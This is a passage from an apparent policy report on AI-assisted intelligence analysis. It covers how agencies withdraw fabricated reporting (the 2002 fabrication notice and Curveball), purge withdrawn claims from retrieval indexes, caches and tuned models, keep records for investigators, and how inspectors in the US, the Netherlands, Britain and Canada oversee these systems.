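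These detection rates are illustrative, but studies have observed the behaviour. Dietlind Cymek found in a 2018 laboratory study that people checked an automated system less often when they knew a partner was also monitoring it. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues had earlier found that two-person crews made about as many automation-bias errors as individuals. Using a model as the second reviewer may not solve the problem either. *Trusting the Tool*, which studies language models that look for security flaws in software, describes in its title an "asymmetric deference" to another program's evidence.

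The second reviewer should work on a clean copy, without the first one's name, comments or approval, and the software should reveal both sets of findings only when both people have finished. This isn't always possible in a small office where everyone knows who has read what. Alternatively, the two people can do different jobs. One checks the claims against their sources, while the other never sees the citations and spends the same hour searching for reports that the draft left out. They can't rely on each other's work in the same way, because their jobs are different.

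## Correcting a report after release, and inspection from outside

Reviewers miss some errors, and others come to light only after a report is released. Suppose the minister has the careful version of the report on the missile brigade, which says the informant was repeating a colleague's remark. After release, the claim has three weeks to spread before the informant's case officer establishes that the colleague doesn't exist and the informant made the story up. A claim check couldn't have caught this, because the report repeated the informant's account accurately.

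### What to do once someone finds an error

The agency should take these steps in roughly this order:

1. **Warn the recipients.** The releasing official telephones anyone who might act on the report, before he knows how far the problem extends. "We doubt the source for paragraph 2" is enough for the minister to hold her forces back. A written notice then goes to the whole distribution list and asks who else has a copy.
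2. **Preserve the logs.** The model owner stops all automatic deletion, and the curator saves a sealed copy of the retrieval collection. If anyone starts removing things first, the clean-up may destroy the evidence.
3. **Withdraw the report.** If a single claim has failed, a corrected version can replace the old one. If a source lied, the agency also suspends everything else he supplied until someone has reassessed it.
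4. **Find every product and dataset that used it.** These may include other agencies' reports, briefing notes, watch lists and tuning examples.
5. **Correct them.** The owner of each product decides whether its judgements still hold without the claim, and tells that product's readers.
6. **Establish the cause.** Someone who had no part in the report should lead this.
7. **Change the procedure.** The agency can rerun the saved case to see whether the new procedure catches the original error.

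Warning the recipients is difficult if an agency hasn't tracked who read the report. In 2024 Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) published a review of how the country's agencies had shared intelligence on Chinese political interference. NSIRA found that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) and the public safety department had no system for tracking who had received and read particular products. Without one, an agency can send a correction to its distribution list, but it can't tell whether the people who read the original have seen it.

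Correcting a product also means revising the judgments that relied on the faulty reporting. In the earlier example, three independent reports raised the probability of a move to about 88%. If one of the sources turns out to be a fabricator, the probability falls to 64%, and "very likely" becomes "likely". If all three reports came from him, it falls back to 10%. The analyst can make the right correction only if someone recorded where each report came from.

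The withdrawal notice should identify the claim that failed and explain why it failed. An agency can also withdraw a report over its quality, as the CIA did in February 2026 when its director ordered 19 products retracted or revised. Quality is partly a matter of opinion, so an official could use this power to suppress an unwelcome assessment. Giving a specific reason and keeping the original text where inspectors can read it make that harder.

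### The fabrication notice of May 2002

The best-documented failed attempt to withdraw a source's reporting appears in the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 presidential commission report on US intelligence about weapons of mass destruction. A source connected to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile opposition group, had told the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that Iraq had mobile facilities for making biological weapons. In May 2002 the DIA's Defense HUMINT Service, which ran human sources, issued a notice that he was a fabricator. Several months later, analysts began using his reporting again. It appeared in the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons and in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The WMD Commission found that a known fabricator's information had also gone into the President's Daily Brief months after the notice.

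The service had sent out the notice but never recalled the reports. It had no procedure for reissuing them with a warning, and nobody had attached the notice to them electronically. An analyst who opened one of the reports saw the original text. To avoid using it, she had to remember the notice and recognise that the report came from that source, which wasn't always obvious from the report.

A human check failed for a similar reason. Officials went through Powell's draft at meetings on 2 and 3 February. A Defense HUMINT division chief who knew about the notice, and knew the source was bad, attended both but did not speak up. He later said he had not known the information came from that source. The commission blamed his service for not reviewing the material beforehand.

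The WMD Commission concluded that reporting from the exile group's sources had a "negligible" effect on the overall assessments. Most of the biological weapons case rested on another fabricator, code-named Curveball, whom a foreign service handled. But analysts had at first taken the exile group's source as confirmation of Curveball, so a proper recall would have shown how little support Curveball had.

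The withdrawal of Curveball's own reporting was slow for different reasons. By the end of October 2003, CIA analysts investigating in Iraq had reported that his account was "all false". The CIA and Defense HUMINT recalled his reporting only after CIA officers questioned him in March 2004. According to the CIA's inspector general, senior managers wanted the weapons search in Iraq to finish first, the agency was still trying to get access to him, and its analysts disagreed. Some of those analysts also told the commission that managers worried about how a retraction would look to their superiors.

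The managers' caution was partly reasonable, since they feared disavowing him and then finding that his story held up. A temporary status would have avoided that choice. Once a serious doubt arises, the curator can mark a source's reports "under review", which stops anyone from citing them in new products during the investigation. If the source turns out to be honest, she removes the mark.

### The same failure in a retrieval collection

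A modern search system can easily repeat the mistake of 2002. Suppose the agency adds a notice to its retrieval collection: "Reporting from source 31 is withdrawn. He invented his information." The informant's report on the brigade, HR-0417, remains in the collection. When an analyst asks whether the brigade has received orders to move, HR-0417 again ranks second. The notice doesn't mention a brigade or a move, so it ranks far below the ten passages that the system copies into the model's input. The model writes its answer from HR-0417 and cites the report accurately, but it never receives the notice.

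The software should store a withdrawal as a status on the report and on every passage taken from it, and exclude withdrawn passages before it ranks anything. Adding the word "withdrawn" to the text and telling the model to heed it is less reliable, because models sometimes fail to follow instructions. The curator should also be able to find all of a source's reports by the code assigned to that source, since a notice about a person is of little use if the files contain only report numbers.

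If the curator deleted HR-0417 outright and a partner service later sent it again, or an engineer restored a backup, nothing in the collection would identify it as withdrawn. The curator should instead keep a short entry with the report's number, its hash and the reason for withdrawal, and have the software check new arrivals against it. The hash won't match a translation or a paraphrase, so someone also needs to search for the claim by meaning.

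### Where a withdrawn claim survives

Before AI, an agency could search its finished reports for the number HR-0417 and correct those that cited it. Even this was impossible for much of the reporting on Iraq. In 2005 the WMD Commission noted that the US agencies had no mechanism for electronically tracking the sources behind finished intelligence. Endnotes have since helped, but AI systems create copies that have no endnotes:

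| Where the claim remains | What is stored there | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | Passages from the report, and the lists of numbers used to find them | Remove both and rebuild that part of the index. Deleting the original file may leave them in place |
| Cache | A saved answer that the system returns when someone repeats a question | Delete every saved answer whose log lists the passage |
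| Summaries | The claim in other words, often without the report number | Trace them through the machine records, then have a person correct each one |
| An agent's notes | Conclusions that the agent saved for later tasks | Delete the notes and repeat the tasks that used them |
| Tuned model | Changes to the parameters, with no separate record to delete | Return to an earlier version, or tune again without the report |
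| Copies held by others | Files that partners or contractors downloaded | Notify them and ask for written confirmation of what they removed |

Summaries of summaries are the hardest to trace. Suppose the machine records show that the system retrieved HR-0417 for 40 answers. It cited the report in 14 of them, but the report may also have influenced the other 26. Analysts used some of these answers in five documents. Two of the five went into the retrieval collection, and four more documents then drew on those two. These four cite those two documents, not HR-0417, so a search for HR-0417 would find at most five of the nine. Investigators have to follow the chain from each document to the next until they find no new ones.

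A tuned model needs the most drastic treatment. For a claim that could affect a military decision, it is safer to retire the model than to rely on "unlearning" methods, which try to suppress particular knowledge without repeating the training, because the knowledge can return. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models treated with one group of these methods still held, on average, 21% of the knowledge the researchers had tried to remove. When the team stored the parameters less precisely, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%.

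After the clean-up, the model owner should ask the system the questions that used to produce the claim, first with search on and then with it off. If the claim doesn't reappear in 60 attempts, the system could still be producing it about 5% of the time, by the same shortcut as in an error audit. ODNI's ICD 505 gives no method for removing a claim that a system has already used.

### What an investigator needs

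To assign responsibility fairly, an investigator has to reconstruct what each person could have known at the time. She needs six kinds of record:

| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| The version of the data | Whether the crucial document was in the collection that day, and with what caveats |
| The retrieved passages | Whether the search missed the document or the model received it |
| The prompt and standing instructions | Whether the analyst asked a leading question, or the model departed from an instruction |
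| The edits | Whether the false words came from the model, the analyst or an editor |
| The time allowed for review | Whether anyone could have done the check properly |
| The approvals | Who released the report, and what that person knew about unchecked claims |

Responsibility for a false sentence depends on what each person knew and had time to check. Suppose a released draft stated that the brigade "has orders to move", and the records show that the model received the source passage with its caveat but left the caveat out. If the analyst had four hours for the draft and never opened the source, much of the fault is hers. If her manager gave her only 40 minutes to check 60 claims, the manager bears more of the responsibility. The model owner also bears more if he knew that this version often dropped caveats and told nobody.

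Ordinary access logs may not be enough for outside inspectors. In its *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (June 2026), the Dutch Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) examined how the country's civilian and military services, the AIVD and MIVD, handle bulk datasets. These are large collections of personal data, mostly about people the services are not investigating. The committee found that the services' logs showed who had searched which data, but often not whether that person was entitled to see it at the time, because permissions had changed and staff had moved between departments. It was also hard to tell from the logs whether someone had only looked up the data or gone on to use it.

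The same gaps would undermine an inquiry into a machine-written draft, although the report was not about language models. If an analyst missed a document, the investigator has to know whether she had permission to read it at the time. Her permissions may have changed since then, so the log should save the permissions in force at the time of each query.

Knowing the outcome also distorts an investigator's judgement. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. An agency can reduce this problem by giving five other analysts the same draft, sources and deadline without telling them what went wrong. If four of them miss the error too, disciplining the original analyst will do little to prevent similar errors.

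### Inspectors general and ombudsmen in the United States

An agency's own investigator may still be reluctant to blame a system that her director championed. Inspectors general, who audit and investigate US agencies, report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. They can examine a failure in analysis in some detail, as the CIA's inspector general did with the slow withdrawal of Curveball's reporting. In 2017 the Pentagon's inspector general investigated complaints that leaders at Central Command had distorted analysis of Islamic State. He did not substantiate the main allegation, but was troubled that so many analysts believed it.

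Inspectors' public reviews of AI contain almost no error rates, though classified ones may. The law also lets the Director of National Intelligence stop an investigation by the intelligence community's inspector general to protect vital national security interests, but the director must explain the decision to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. Federal News Network reports that the current inspector general, Christopher Fox, supports a provision in the House's pending bill that would give him law enforcement powers. He argues that they could help preserve evidence and protect whistleblowers. The powers would be less useful if the agency had never kept logs than if someone had deliberately deleted them.

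Analysts who think a report is biased or badly argued can go to an ombudsman at ODNI. In January 2021 the ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, reported that analysts of Russia and analysts of China had applied the terms "influence" and "interference" differently when assessing threats to the 2020 election. A check of individual citations would miss that kind of inconsistency. But an ombudsman relies largely on people who notice a problem and are willing to complain, so if nobody notices that a search tool regularly leaves out dissenting reports, the ombudsman probably won't find out.

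### The Dutch review committee

The CTIVD has been examining automated tools for longer than most oversight bodies. Its *Automated OSINT* (2022) covered software that the Dutch services use to search open sources. The CTIVD explained that a single search could query hundreds of sources at once, including location data from mobile phones and leaked data about social media users. A user might see one network diagram and have little idea which source had supplied a particular link.

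The committee found that the services did not understand well enough how the tools worked. The services then ran a pilot project and drew up a framework for assessing the risks. By October 2023, they had spent nearly two years assessing them. In a follow-up that month, according to Computable (2023), the committee told the services to start reducing the risks within twelve weeks and to keep a complete, regularly updated list of their tools.

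The June 2026 report makes 13 recommendations, according to *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in* (2026), by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. One is to investigate automated data lineage, which would show where data came from, how the services processed it and which facts in their intelligence products rely on it. An agency with such a system could find most of the products that relied on a withdrawn report. In the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026), the two responsible ministers agreed to look into it, but warned about storage, data-centre capacity and security. They also want to weigh the cost of storage against the value of knowing how the services used particular data. Their concern about storage is fair for millions of rows of telephone numbers, but weaker for the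 few hundred reports behind an assessment that could lead to war.

The CTIVD also found that the services had exempted some bulk datasets from the usual rules, including the legal limits on how long they could keep the data. The services did so because they used these datasets only to support their work, for example to improve models or applications. The CTIVD considered the separation of staff around these datasets a reasonable safeguard in practice, but found no legal basis for the exemption. The ministers replied that the datasets contain mostly technical data, accepted that the legal basis was missing, and promised to address this in a new law. Until then, the services could continue to improve models with data that had passed its deletion deadline.

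The committee has also begun an exploratory study of AI and automated data analysis at both services. According to the CTIVD's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the study aims to give a broad picture of how the services use these tools and of the risks, especially to citizens' rights. The committee will then decide whether to investigate the lawfulness of those uses. The report gives no findings yet.

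### Oversight in Britain and Canada

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's inspectors check how the agencies use surveillance powers, and the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament examines their wider work. Outsiders can't easily tell how closely either has looked at AI in analysis. In an older case that did not involve AI, the tribunal that hears complaints about the agencies ruled in January 2023 that MI5, the domestic security service, had unlawfully held surveillance data for years because it lacked proper controls on keeping and deleting it. The commissioner's inspectors learned of the problem only when MI5 told them in early 2019.

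In October 2025 Canada's NSIRA notified ministers of a broader review of how departments define, use and govern AI in national security and intelligence. According to NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025), the agency may inspect some technical systems independently, which would give better evidence than a questionnaire. No findings appear to be public yet.

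CSIS planned to start testing AI tools for transcription and translation in early 2026, according to CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026). This timing may help CSIS, because reviewers could ask it to save the original recordings and log the errors before the tools become routine. In 2024, a federal advisory group urged the security agencies to publish detailed descriptions of their AI uses, meadowlakeNOW reports.

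### What inspectors can't see

Inspectors have broad access to secret material held by their own country's agencies. The CTIVD has direct access to the services' systems and can question staff under oath. NSIRA can see everything except Cabinet confidences, the records of ministers' private deliberations. That exception could matter when an inquiry needs to know what ministers did with a false report. The bigger gap is in access to foreign services' files. If a partner service supplied the informant's report, a Dutch inspector can't search that service's files to find out who the informant was.

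The public sees even less. In 2025 the CTIVD finished one report that it shared only with a parliamentary committee, although its report on bulk datasets has no secret version. Leaving error rates out of a public summary may protect a source, but then outsiders can't tell whether the inspectors measured them.

An inspector's legal mandate can also be too narrow. The CTIVD judges whether the services act lawfully, and leaves their effectiveness to ministers, parliament and the national audit office. The two overlap somewhat, because Dutch law requires careful processing, which the CTIVD interprets as including accurate and up-to-date data. The CTIVD could probably object if a service kept a withdrawn accusation against a named person, but it would have less reason to assess the quality of a forecast about a missile brigade.

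Staffing limits how much of this access inspectors can use. The CTIVD's complaints department has only recently recovered from understaffing, and in May 2025 the chair of Britain's parliamentary committee warned publicly that the committee had too few staff to do its job. NSIRA's *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists nine reviews completed that year across all subjects. Judging the sample in one basic error audit takes about 50 hours. Doing this for each of the CIA's 300 AI projects would take 15,000 hours, or about ten inspectors working full-time for a year, so inspectors have to choose the systems whose errors could do the most harm. They can then take random samples within those systems, as the CTIVD already does at least twice a year when it checks how the services handle unknown software vulnerabilities.

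Vendors are the hardest to inspect. An inspector's powers usually apply to the agency, while the company holds the training data, its own test results and the history of changes to the model. The CTIVD needs the resident's consent to enter a home but may otherwise enter any place. This power is of little use when the vendor's offices are in California. The agency can secure access for inspectors in the purchase contract if it asks for it before signing.

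For work that could lead to the use of force, the contract should also require the vendor to keep each version of the model available for as long as the agency keeps the reports written with it. Vendors regularly retire models, and an inquiry can begin a year after the error. By then, the version that wrote the false sentence may no longer run anywhere, and the investigator will have only the saved output.
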